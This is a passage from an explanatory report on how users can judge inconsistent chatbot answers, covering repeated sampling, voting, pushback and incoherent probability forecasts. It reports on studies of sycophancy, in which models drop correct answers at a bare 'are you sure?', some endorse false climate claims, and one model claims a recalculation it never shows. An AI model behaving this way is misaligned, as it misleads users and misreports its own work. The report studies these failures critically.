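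Variation multiplied the odds of an error by more than five. Consistency reduced them by only about a third.

This difference will grow if better training mostly removes the errors that vary. Imagine an older and a newer model answering the same 1,000 questions several times each, with the following made-up results:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answers agree | 600 | 850 |
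| Right, answers vary | 150 | 70 |
| Wrong, answers vary | 200 | 30 |
| Wrong, answers agree | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of error overall | 25% | 8% |
| Chance of error when answers vary | 57% | 30% |
| Chance of error when answers agree | 7.7% | 5.6% |

Agreement between answers lowers the older model's chance of error by more than two thirds, from 25% to 7.7%, but lowers the newer model's by less than a third, from 8% to 5.6%. Disagreement roughly doubles the older model's chance of error and nearly quadruples the newer model's. The newer model's matching answers are still the least likely in the table to be wrong, but someone who already knows that the model is right 92% of the time learns little from a match.

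One reason why errors become more consistent may be that newer models reason before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, an open model from 2025 whose reasoning users can switch on and off. This matters because two different models would also differ in their training. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem in five sets and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular answer $a$, that chance is

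$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If five answers are wrong and four of them match, the proportion of matching pairs among the wrong answers is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$. On a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question, switching on reasoning raised the average proportion from 0.59 to 0.77 for the larger of two Qwen3 models. The average rose in all ten comparisons across the two model sizes and five question sets.

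Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On one mathematics test, voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. So voting still helped the models that reasoned, but they had fewer errors for it to fix.

### Hard questions and votes that backfire

Consistent answers are least reliable when the questions are hard for the model. In Ding's data on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers agreed. In a small 2026 check on 48 of the questions, that error rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had higher agreement than Sonnet but was slightly less accurate overall, at 58% compared with 63%. An accuracy of 58% is low for Opus on these questions, so the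 prompts or the answer key may be part of the cause.

Multiple-choice questions can also produce agreement that has little to do with the subject. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of questions, so some of the apparent agreement must have come from the position of an option. Ku found no such effect when shuffling the options in the law school questions. The possibility of this effect is another reason for the traveller to ask an open question, or at least to change the order of any options she lists.

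Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that high-agreement answers to hard questions were right between 42% and 83% of the time. Even when at least 98% of GPT-4.1-mini's fifty answers to a science question agreed, there was a 17% chance that the most common answer in another batch would be different. Differences between the prompts probably explain some of this.

Taking a majority vote among a chatbot's repeated answers lowers the chance of a right answer when its most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot has a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority of three answers will be right 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven 25% of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 answers to each of 198 science questions from two small models released in 2024. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B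 and on 66% for Llama 3 8B.

Voting still raised overall accuracy, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because it helped a lot on a minority of questions. A question counts as harmed even if the model was nearly always wrong and voting only removed its occasional lucky answer. The more serious problem is that agreement didn't show which questions voting would help. When at least 75% of the answers agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 53% of the time and Llama's 29%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. A strong model should rarely do this badly on passport rules, but voting will still hurt accuracy on any question where the model has learned the wrong rule.

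### Choosing the most consistent chatbot

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about choosing the chatbot that contradicts itself least, even if inconsistent answers are more often wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, would endorse their own work. For example, they asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the rewritten question. They adjusted the agreement rate for chance, so a model that agreed with itself 80% of the time on a yes-or-no check would score $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$.

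The researchers then compared the scores with how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in realistic clinical cases. Models that gave more consistent answers also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on standard tests.

The model does two different tasks here, so this isn't evidence about repeat inconsistency. A model could score well partly by approving whatever it had written, including its mistakes. The result is more relevant to a user who asks a chatbot to check its own answer than to one who asks the same question again. Ten models are also too few to rule out other explanations. But Kim, Wu and colleagues' tests of security advice suggest the same thing, since the most consistent model, Llama 4, gave the worst advice.

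A model is more likely to be wrong on questions where its answers vary than on questions where they don't. But a model whose answers vary less than another's is not necessarily more accurate, just as the more consistent eyewitnesses were hardly more accurate overall. The traveller should choose a chatbot by its accuracy on entry rules, then use inconsistency to decide which of its answers to check.

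### Testing a newer model

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest closed models in these experiments, were available by mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. *Consistency Is Not Correction*, a November 2026 paper on AI agents, still treats agreement as an unreliable sign of correctness, citing several of the same studies. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but that alone wouldn't show whether their remaining errors vary across repeated answers.

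Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring this directly. Before relying on consistency in a new field, someone should ask the model a small set of questions with known answers and count how many of its errors are consistent. The traveller could ask three times about each of twenty entry rules that she can look up. If the chatbot is good, though, she might find only one or two errors, too few to learn much from. An organisation that tests chatbots for consumers could ask a thousand questions and publish the results for each new version.

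## When is a changed answer a correction, and when is it a warning?

Suppose that, within one conversation, the chatbot tells the traveller she needs six months' validity on her passport, she replies "Are you sure?", and it apologises and tells her she doesn't. Whether the second answer is a correction depends on why the chatbot changed it. It looks like one because people who change an answer on reflection often have a reason.

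### Would the answer have changed anyway?

A useful test is to ask whether the chatbot would have changed its answer whether or not the first one was right. Let $r$ be the probability that it abandons a right answer when challenged, and $w$ the probability that it abandons a wrong one. After a reversal,

$$\text{odds that the first answer was right} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{r}{w}.$$

Suppose the chatbot's first answers are right 80% of the time, so that the yes starts with odds of 4 to 1. If the chatbot abandons 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the odds don't move. The reversal carries no information about the passport rule, and the traveller should still have a credence of 0.8 in the yes, even though the chatbot's latest answer is no. (A yes and a no from separate conversations would normally cancel, but there the second answer is a fresh attempt at the question.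 Here it is only a reaction to her doubt.)

Now suppose the chatbot abandons wrong answers three times as often as right ones, 60% against 20%. The odds on yes fall to 4/3, a credence of 0.57. The reversal is evidence against the yes, but the yes is still more likely right than wrong. In 1,000 such conversations, the chatbot would abandon 160 of its 800 right answers and correct 120 of its 200 wrong ones. If it had stood by its yes, the traveller's credence would have risen to 0.89.

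The new answer is more probable than the old one only if $w/r$ is greater than the prior odds, which are 4 here. The same condition determines whether challenging the chatbot makes it more accurate. The threshold is higher for chatbots whose first answers are more accurate. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would have to abandon wrong answers more than 19 times as often as right ones before a user should switch to its new answer.

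The table compares four causes of a change from yes to no, with made-up probabilities and the same starting credence of 0.8.

| Cause | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Credence in "yes" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence: the chatbot finds and follows an official page that is right 99% of the time | 1% | 99% | 0.04 |
| Further reasoning: it checks its steps | 10% | 60% | 0.40 |
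| Irrelevant wording: the new phrasing favours "no" | 40% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Social pressure: the user sounds doubtful | 40% | 40% | 0.80 |

Reversals under pressure may still carry a little information if the AI changes its answer more easily when it was already unsettled. In the three-kinds model, suppose a challenge reverses 60% of answers on unsettled questions and 20% of all others, whether right or wrong. A reversal then lowers the traveller's credence after one yes from 0.82 to 0.76, because answers on unsettled questions are wrong more often.

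### What happens when users push back

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A November 2026 report on AI and climate information by UNESCO and University College London shows how strong it can be. The whole project covered up to 33 models, nine datasets and 13 languages, according to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026). In the pressure test, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and then by offering fabricated evidence (*AI gets climate science right*, Global Issues, 2026).

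Every model gave way on some answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) also reports that some models ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, though this is a share of the changed answers, not of all answers. The timing matters because a model that changes its answer after seeing fabricated evidence might just be weighing evidence badly, but that can't explain a change in response to "I don't think that's right", which contains no evidence.

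The researchers challenged only right answers, so they measured $r$ but not $w$. Their result still limits how strongly a reversal can count against the first answer. If models abandon about a third of their right answers by the end of the challenges, then $w/r$ can't be much above 3, even if they abandon every wrong answer. On figures like these, a traveller who starts at 4 to 1 should still prefer the first answer, even if the model changes it when she presses.

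University of Arizona's *Study* (2026), a press release about a paper in *Scientific Reports*, gives a result about the other half of the ratio. The researchers tested seven models in long conversations, and four of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected all of their errors when given a second chance. This is weak reassurance, because a chatbot that changed its answer every time would also correct every error on a yes-or-no question. Some models did switch back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. All seven were also easier to mislead about obscure topics, which is a problem for anyone asking about a small country's entry rules. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

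*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Six models, again old ones, judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed 4% to 11% of the verdicts, and telling the model that it was wrong changed 15% to 34%. Jittham reports about three times as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, but the models also had more right answers to change. These counts imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, whereas Jittham reports a fall of 6. If the 6-point fall is correct, the models changed about 26% of their right answers and 24% of their wrong ones, so a reversal gave almost no information about whether the first answer was right.

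Other experiments give very different numbers. In a 2023 study that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites, a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a test on mathematics and medicine in which most changes went from wrong to right. Such counts depend heavily on how many first answers were wrong, so a user needs to know separately how often models correct wrong answers and how often they abandon right ones. The source of the pressure can also matter. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed models other models' answers, and unanimous wrong answers misled them much more than unanimous right ones corrected them.

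### When a second look helps

The most informative experiment on current models is in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 short exchanges. Each exchange contained a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. They also ran the same exchanges without the user's line, to separate the effect of the challenge from the variation that occurs anyway.

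On arithmetic problems, two models from the same company reacted in opposite ways when a user disagreed fairly confidently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, because it redid the sum. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies showed new calculations, but under most of the polite challenges 70% to 91% did, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 16 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, so its reversals were weak evidence that the first answer had been right. In one exchange, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a new wrong number.

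Huang and Zhang also planted a full written calculation as Sonnet's earlier answer, sometimes with an error in one step. Under one form of challenge, Sonnet abandoned the faulty calculation in 57% of replies and the sound one in 6%. Under another, it did so in 38% and 4%. In both cases $w/r$ is about 9.5, so a change of answer would lower a user's credence in the first answer from 0.8 to 0.30, and the user should accept the change as a correction. However, the test covered only 21 sets of problems, and a repeat on new ones didn't clearly confirm that a sound calculation makes Sonnet less likely to abandon a right answer.

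For the traveller, then, visible work is a better sign than an apology. But a model can't work out another country's passport rules by reasoning alone, although more reasoning might reveal that it had confused the date of arrival with the date of departure. If it hasn't looked anything up and can't point to a mistake in its first answer, the change probably has little to do with the rules.

### When only the wording changed

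An answer can also change because of how the question is posed. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In another, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the chatbot advises keeping it.

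The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots. The chatbots backed the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. So in at least 36% of the pairs, a chatbot backed the existing version but not the new one. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

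Some of this caution may be reasonable, since repealing a policy can be disruptive and its adoption is slight evidence in its favour. But the prompts gave no such reasons, and the difference is large. If the staffer asks both ways and gets "don't start" and "don't repeal", the second answer doesn't correct the first. Both may come from a preference for leaving things alone, in which case neither is much evidence about birds or emissions. Asking another chatbot in the same words wouldn't help much, since only 6.2% of the variation in advice depended on which chatbot answered.

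The same study found no strong sign of this lean in recipes or advice on home heating. Two versions of a question also don't always get equally accurate answers. In the climate report, models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% in Swahili. If a chatbot gives opposite answers to the same climate question in the two languages, the English answer is more likely to be right, even though the language has nothing to do with the climate.

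### Experts who change their minds

People face the same problem with human experts. Bennington's philosophy dissertation, *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (2020), argues that a layperson should sometimes follow an expert who changes their mind, even against the current consensus, if the change seems to be based on evidence and the expert shows no sign of bias. Such a change can even add weight to what the expert now says. One of Bennington's examples is the physicist Richard Muller, a former climate sceptic who came to accept that humans are the main cause of global warming.

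The likelihood test explains why Muller's change is impressive. Someone who has publicly doubted a claim is unlikely to accept it on poor evidence, so the change is much more probable if the claim is true. A convert who enjoys attention is less convincing, because an improbable new theory can attract attention whether or not it is true. A chatbot has a different bias, as its answers tend to move towards the user's view, so a change *against* what the user seems to want is the closest parallel to Muller's. If the traveller writes that she hopes to avoid renewing her passport, and the chatbot first reassures her and then withdraws the reassurance, she should take the second answer seriously.

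An expert can also lose trust by staying consistent. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), a working paper from Waseda University, models this with a pot that is either blue or red. In each round, an advisor gets several clues to the colour, each right with probability 3/5, and recommends a colour to a guesser. An unbiased advisor wants the guess to be right, while a biased one wants the guesser to choose a particular colour, whatever the pot. Repeated advice might therefore come from bias, and revised advice might mean that the advisor knew little at first.

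In this version of the model, a guesser with no clues of her own should always follow the latest advice. Biased advisors never change their recommendation, so a revision proves that the advisor is unbiased. It also means that the advisor has seen more clues than before. Once the guesser has good enough clues of her own, she can have reason to reject both repeated and revised advice.

Laboratory participants were more suspicious than the theory predicted. Even when they had no clues of their own, they followed the advice only about 75% of the time, and less often after a revision or a long run of identical advice. They followed automated advisors more, and the dilemma was weaker with them. That extra trust may be sensible for a machine that follows a known rule, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a chatbot that has just backed down. A chatbot that answers "Are you sure?" without searching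 has no new clues, unlike the advisor in the experiment, which gets them every round.

### Would punishing every change reward stubbornness?

A developer who counted only abandoned right answers would give a perfect score to a chatbot that never changed its mind. But it would be no better at responding to challenges than a chatbot that always gave in. The rates $r$ and $w$ are both 0 for the first chatbot and both 1 for the second, so the user learns nothing from challenging either one's answers. A fair test has to give a higher score for a larger gap between the two rates.

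Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether this is a problem in practice, using four small open models and four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure, and when it answered incorrectly, it received a note with relevant evidence. Before any extra training, the models gave in to the pressure 17% to 74% of the time on average, and they corrected 54% to 64% of their errors after receiving the evidence.

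The researchers then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. This succeeded in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence on at least one measure. These losses ranged from tiny to severe. In the worst case, on one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1's rate of giving in to pressure fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting errors when it saw evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points. Training the models both to resist pressure and to use evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

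So punishing change can produce stubborn advisors, at least among small models. But on questions about lesser-known people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 better at both. Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic also shows that a larger model can be selective about when it changes an answer. Users should be selective too. If the traveller gave up on every chatbot that changed an answer, she would lose the ones that correct themselves after reading a new page and keep some that repeat last year's rule whatever she shows them.

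### How to challenge an answer

The safest challenge gives the chatbot something to check without hinting at the answer the user would like. The traveller could ask, "Which official page gives this rule, and what does it require?" If she has found a page herself, she should paste in the text without adding her own view. Ma and colleagues found that all four models used the same evidence less well when the user presented it as their own opinion. For one model, the share of errors corrected fell from 60% to 45%.

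No polite way of challenging an answer is safe with every model. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its answers 38 percentage points more often when it met a fairly confident opposing opinion than when it was not challenged. A mild objection that named no alternative added only 5 points. For Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the mild objection 22. Pressure also made several models more likely to answer "no", even when the question was reversed, which is another reason to ask an open question.

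Even a neutral-sounding request for reasons on both sides can make a model's answers less accurate. In Jittham's study, models that listed reasons for and against their verdicts and then judged again were more accurate than after a flat contradiction, but less accurate than in their first answers. Pressing repeatedly is worse. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that most of the change happens at the first push, but in *SPINE* (2026), which tested longer conversations, every model gave way more often as the turns went on.

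It also matters which answers a user challenges. Suppose the traveller hopes that there is no six-month rule, so she accepts every no and challenges every yes. Her chatbot's first answers are right 80% of the time, and when challenged it reverses 40% of them, whether they were right or wrong. She ends up with a no 88% of the time if there is no rule and 52% of the time if there is one. Someone who started at even odds and heard only her final no should be about 63% confident that she can travel, compared with 80% if she had accepted the first answer. She can avoid this bias by deciding, before she reads the answer, whether to challenge it.

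## Can one learn from an advisor whose answers do not fit together?

A chatbot's answers to different questions can also conflict. Suppose the traveller plans a boat trip for Saturday and asks a chatbot for the probability of rain. It gives 0.7. In a separate conversation she asks for the probability that the day stays dry, and it gives 0.5. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

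If she adopted both figures, 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, she could lose money whatever the weather. She should then think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets would cost her $1.20 and pay exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that only incoherent probabilities are open to one.

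### Why copying the expert fails

The simplest way to learn from an expert is to copy her probabilities. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes this rule as

$$P(H \mid \text{advisor has } P') = P'(H),$$

where $H$ is any claim, $P$ gives the hearer's credences and $P'$ the advisor's. Applied to the boat trip, it tells the traveller to have a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which no coherent person can do. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, notes that someone who defers to one report after another ends up with the last one. That is sensible if the expert learned something in between. Here it would leave the traveller at 0.5 for rain, or at 0.7 if she had happened to ask the questions in the other order. When reports contradict each other, Roussos concludes, deference needs help from another method, such as pooling.

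Elga contrasts this rule with a second one, for a hearer who knows something the advisor doesn't. If a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that someone has been seeding the clouds, the cloud-seeder should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew. The hearer therefore uses $P'(H \mid X)$ instead of $P'(H)$, where $X$ is the extra information. This doesn't help with incoherence either, because both rules assume that the advisor has a coherent set of probabilities. Suppose the traveller sees dark clouds, which are four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. If she starts from the chatbot's 0.7 for rain, her probability of rain rises to 0.90. If she starts from its 0.5 for no rain, which implies 0.5 for rain, it rises to 0.80.

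Elga thinks we should rarely defer completely to an advisor, since nobody should copy a forecaster who is drunk or who is confident of something absurd. A hearer should rely on an imperfect advisor only as much as she would have expected that advisor to be right in the circumstances. Incoherence can be one of those circumstances, though the rule doesn't determine how much it should count.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a person defers to an expert when she would rather base her decisions on the expert's opinions than on her own. The paper proves that this amounts to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own. The proposal was designed for experts who doubt their own expertise, whom the copying rule can't handle. It too assumes that the expert has one precise set of probabilities.

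Still, the idea of handing over decisions is useful with an incoherent advisor. Suppose the traveller wants to cancel the boat trip if the probability of rain exceeds some threshold. The chatbot's figures, 0.5 and 0.7, are both above a threshold of 0.3, so she would cancel, and both below a threshold of 0.8, so she would go. The conflict matters only if her threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If she trusts the chatbot's rough estimate more than her own guess, she can let it decide in the other cases.

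### Repairing the figures

If she needs a single number, she can adjust the two figures so that they add up to 1. One method makes the smallest total squared change, which here means subtracting 0.1 from each. Another divides each figure by the sum of the two. The table also shows a second case, in which a chatbot gives a probability of 0.02 that a holiday cottage will flood and 0.90 that it won't.

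| | Rain / no rain | Flood / no flood |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's figures | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.02 / 0.90 |
| Nearest coherent pair | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.94 |
| Rescaling | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.022 / 0.978 |

The choice of method hardly matters for the boat trip, but for the cottage, one method gives a probability of flooding nearly three times as high as the other. That would greatly change what flood insurance is worth, so the traveller needs a reason to choose one method over the other.

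One reason to prefer the nearest pair is that it reduces the total squared error whether or not it rains. If it rains, the right answers are 1 and 0, and the chatbot's figures have a total squared error of $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.34$. The nearest pair reduces this to $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. If it stays dry, the total falls from 0.74 to 0.72. Rescaling also reduces the total if it stays dry, but raises it slightly, to 0.347, if it rains.

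But that guarantee covers the two figures together, and the traveller may care about only one of them. If it rains, 0.7 was a better forecast than 0.6. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because any win by five points is also a win by one. The nearest repair changes both figures to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both figures. If they are 40% and 30%, it improves the second but worsens the first, which was exactly right.

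### Incoherent answers as noisy measurements

In 1979, Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown suggested treating incoherent probabilities as noisy measurements. A surveyor who measures the three angles of a triangle and gets a total of 181 degrees still uses the measurements to estimate the true angles, making the largest adjustments to those she measured least carefully.

In the first of their two approaches, the hearer estimates the probability that lies behind the advisor's answers. The chatbot's first answer puts rain at 0.7 and its second implies 0.5. If the errors in the two answers are independent and typically of size $s_1$ and $s_2$, a natural estimate is

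$$\frac{0.7/s_1^2 + 0.5/s_2^2}{1/s_1^2 + 1/s_2^2}.$$

If the errors are equal in size, this gives 0.6, the same as the nearest coherent pair. If the chatbot's errors are typically twice as large when the question is about dry weather, the estimate is 0.66. So the nearest coherent pair is the right repair when the traveller has no reason to think one answer is noisier than the other.

A chatbot may not have an underlying probability to estimate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not reflect beliefs in any meaningful sense. The second approach avoids this problem by having the hearer keep her own coherent credences and treat the advisor's figures as evidence, just as she would treat a yes or a no. Suppose it rains on 20% of days at her destination, and the chatbot's records show that it is twice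 as likely to give the pair 0.7 and 0.5 before a rainy day as before a dry one. Her odds on rain then rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a credence of about 0.33. This is lower than either of the chatbot's figures implies, because this chatbot evidently exaggerates.

The second approach is better in principle because it works for any advisor, coherent or not. But the hearer would need to know how often rain follows each possible pair of figures, and there are 121 pairs even when the figures are rounded to the nearest 0.1. Roussos raises this kind of burden as an objection to the approach in general. A workable compromise is to repair the figures first and then check how often it has rained when the repaired figure was about 0.6.

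### Combining several incoherent forecasters

The usual way to combine several forecasters' probabilities is to average them. This works well only if each forecaster is coherent and answers every question, but real experts are often incoherent and often leave questions unanswered. Predd, Osherson and colleagues addressed both problems in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008). They built on Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi's principle of finding the one coherent set of probabilities closest to everyone's figures taken together. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces this principle to the idea of "minimal mutilation", or changing the experts' figures as little as possible.

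The result can depend on whether one makes the probabilities coherent before or after combining them. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines two flu experts. Amira gives a pandemic a probability of 0.5 and no pandemic 0.1, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. If one replaces each expert's probabilities with the nearest coherent pair and then averages, the probability of a pandemic is 0.5, and averaging first gives the same result. If one rescales instead, rescaling first gives 0.54, while averaging first gives 0.5. This is another reason to prefer the nearest pair when one plans to average.

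A group forecast can also give less weight to members whose answers are less coherent. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* describes how to do this by asking each person several related questions and measuring how incoherent the answers are. Suppose a second chatbot gives the traveller coherent probabilities of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. The coherent pair closest to the two chatbots' four figures has a probability of rain of 0.45. If she gives the second chatbot three times the weight of the first (an arbitrary choice), that probability falls to 0.375.

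Predd, Osherson and colleagues found that coherence weighting made group forecasts of sports and economic events more accurate, and *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* extended the method to larger groups. Coherence weighting helps only where coherent forecasters also tend to be accurate, so the traveller needs to know whether that is true of chatbots.

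### Tests of AI forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models' forecasts with ten kinds of consistency check. One checked whether the probabilities given to a claim and its negation, such as rain and no rain, added up to 1. Another checked conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of rain, multiplied by the probability that the boat trip is cancelled if it rains, should equal the probability of both rain and a cancellation. The researchers counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check more than half the time.

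The researchers compared each model's incoherence with its Brier score, which is the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. For all the checks together, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of incoherence. It was 0.69 to 0.92 for the conditional check, but −0.36 to 0.67 for the negation check. So on one set of questions, the models that did worse on negation, as in the rain problem, were if anything better forecasters. The researchers tested few models, and they note that part of the correlation comes from better models doing better at everything.

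*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. Andrews and Sarkar's results are less reassuring. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and put each of 14 related questions in a separate session. They measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. To make the whole set coherent, one would have to change at least one probability by this amount, but would not need to change any by more. The rain forecast scores 0.1. The models' averages ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

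More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). But a hundredfold difference in incoherence went with a difference of only about 10% in error, with Brier scores running from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data may also have covered the test period, which could have distorted the accuracy scores. And because these comparisons are between models, they don't show that a given model's incoherent answers are wrong more often than its coherent ones. The earlier studies did show that a model's answers are wrong more often when they vary on repetition.

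Repeating a question can fail to reveal incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same figure all five times on 95% of questions, so its answers clashed for reasons other than random sampling. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the clashes worse. Asking all 14 questions in one message removed nearly all the incoherence. The traveller could likewise ask for the chances of rain and of a dry day in one message, but she would lose the warning that the clash gave her, and the new figures might be no more accurate.

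Yuan and colleagues tested whether repairing incoherence improves accuracy. They used GPT-5.1 with web search on questions about politics, economics, sport and other topics. The probabilities it gave to a claim and its negation missed a total of 1 by a root-mean-square average of about 0.22, so the rain example is realistic. They then compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Change in Brier score |
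|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its figures coherent | +4.0% |
| A smaller model trained to reconcile the figures, without seeing the reasons for them | −2.7% |
| The same, but shown the reasons | −9.3% |

Asking GPT-5.1 to correct the inconsistencies in its own figures made them perfectly coherent but less accurate. The best remedy used the reasons behind each forecast, although its lead over averaging ten runs could be due to chance. Coherence itself seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The smaller model's forecasts improved by 9.7% when the researchers trained it without any reward for coherence, and by 8.9% when they gave it only ten runs of the same question.

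Paleka and colleagues had also found that forcing a model's forecasts to be more coherent didn't reliably make them more accurate. Improving accuracy may do more for coherence than the other way round. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which training a model on how events turned out made its forecasts more coherent, though it wasn't trained for coherence. If coherence is mostly a by-product of accuracy, it makes sense to use it to choose between forecasters, but imposing it on a poor forecaster won't do much good.

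So the traveller should ask the chatbot what each figure is based on before she settles on the midpoint. If the 0.7 came from the average for the month and the 0.5 from Saturday's weather forecast, she should use the 0.5.

### What incoherence proves

The chatbot's figures for rain and no rain are 0.2 too high in total, so at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more. The traveller can't tell which, and although the two errors must add up to at least 0.2, they could add up to much more. If the right probability of rain is 0.7, the first figure is exactly right and the second is off by 0.2. If it is 0.1, the figures are off by 0.6 and 0.4.

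When the answers are plain statements, incoherence proves that at least one is false, but the more statements there are, the less reason this gives to doubt any one of them. If two statements can't both be true, the traveller's credences in them can't add up to more than 1, so at least one must be 50% or lower. But suppose the chatbot has made ten statements about her route, and she knows only that they can't all be true. Their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so she can still be 90% confident in each. It is therefore worth finding out which statements conflict. If the chatbot's times have the ferry landing after the last bus has left, she should doubt those two times and has less reason to doubt the other eight statements.

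Coherent answers can still all be false. Andrews and Sarkar's example is a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster who gives every question a probability of 0.5 also passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one for negation. Or suppose a chatbot has wrongly learned that Barbados requires British visitors to have six months left on their passports. It might tell a woman going for a week with four months left on hers that her passport isn't valid for the trip, that the airline will turn her away and that she must renew before she flies. Those answers fit together, and she would find nothing wrong until she looked up the rule.

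## Do users notice inconsistency, and do they respond well?

The traveller has been an unusually diligent user so far. She has asked one question ten times, tried a second chatbot and checked whether two probabilities add up to 1. Inconsistency can help an ordinary user only if she gets two conflicting statements, notices the conflict and lowers her confidence by roughly the right amount. She can fail at any of these steps, and an experiment that puts two conflicting answers on one screen can test only the last two.

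### Most contradictions go unseen

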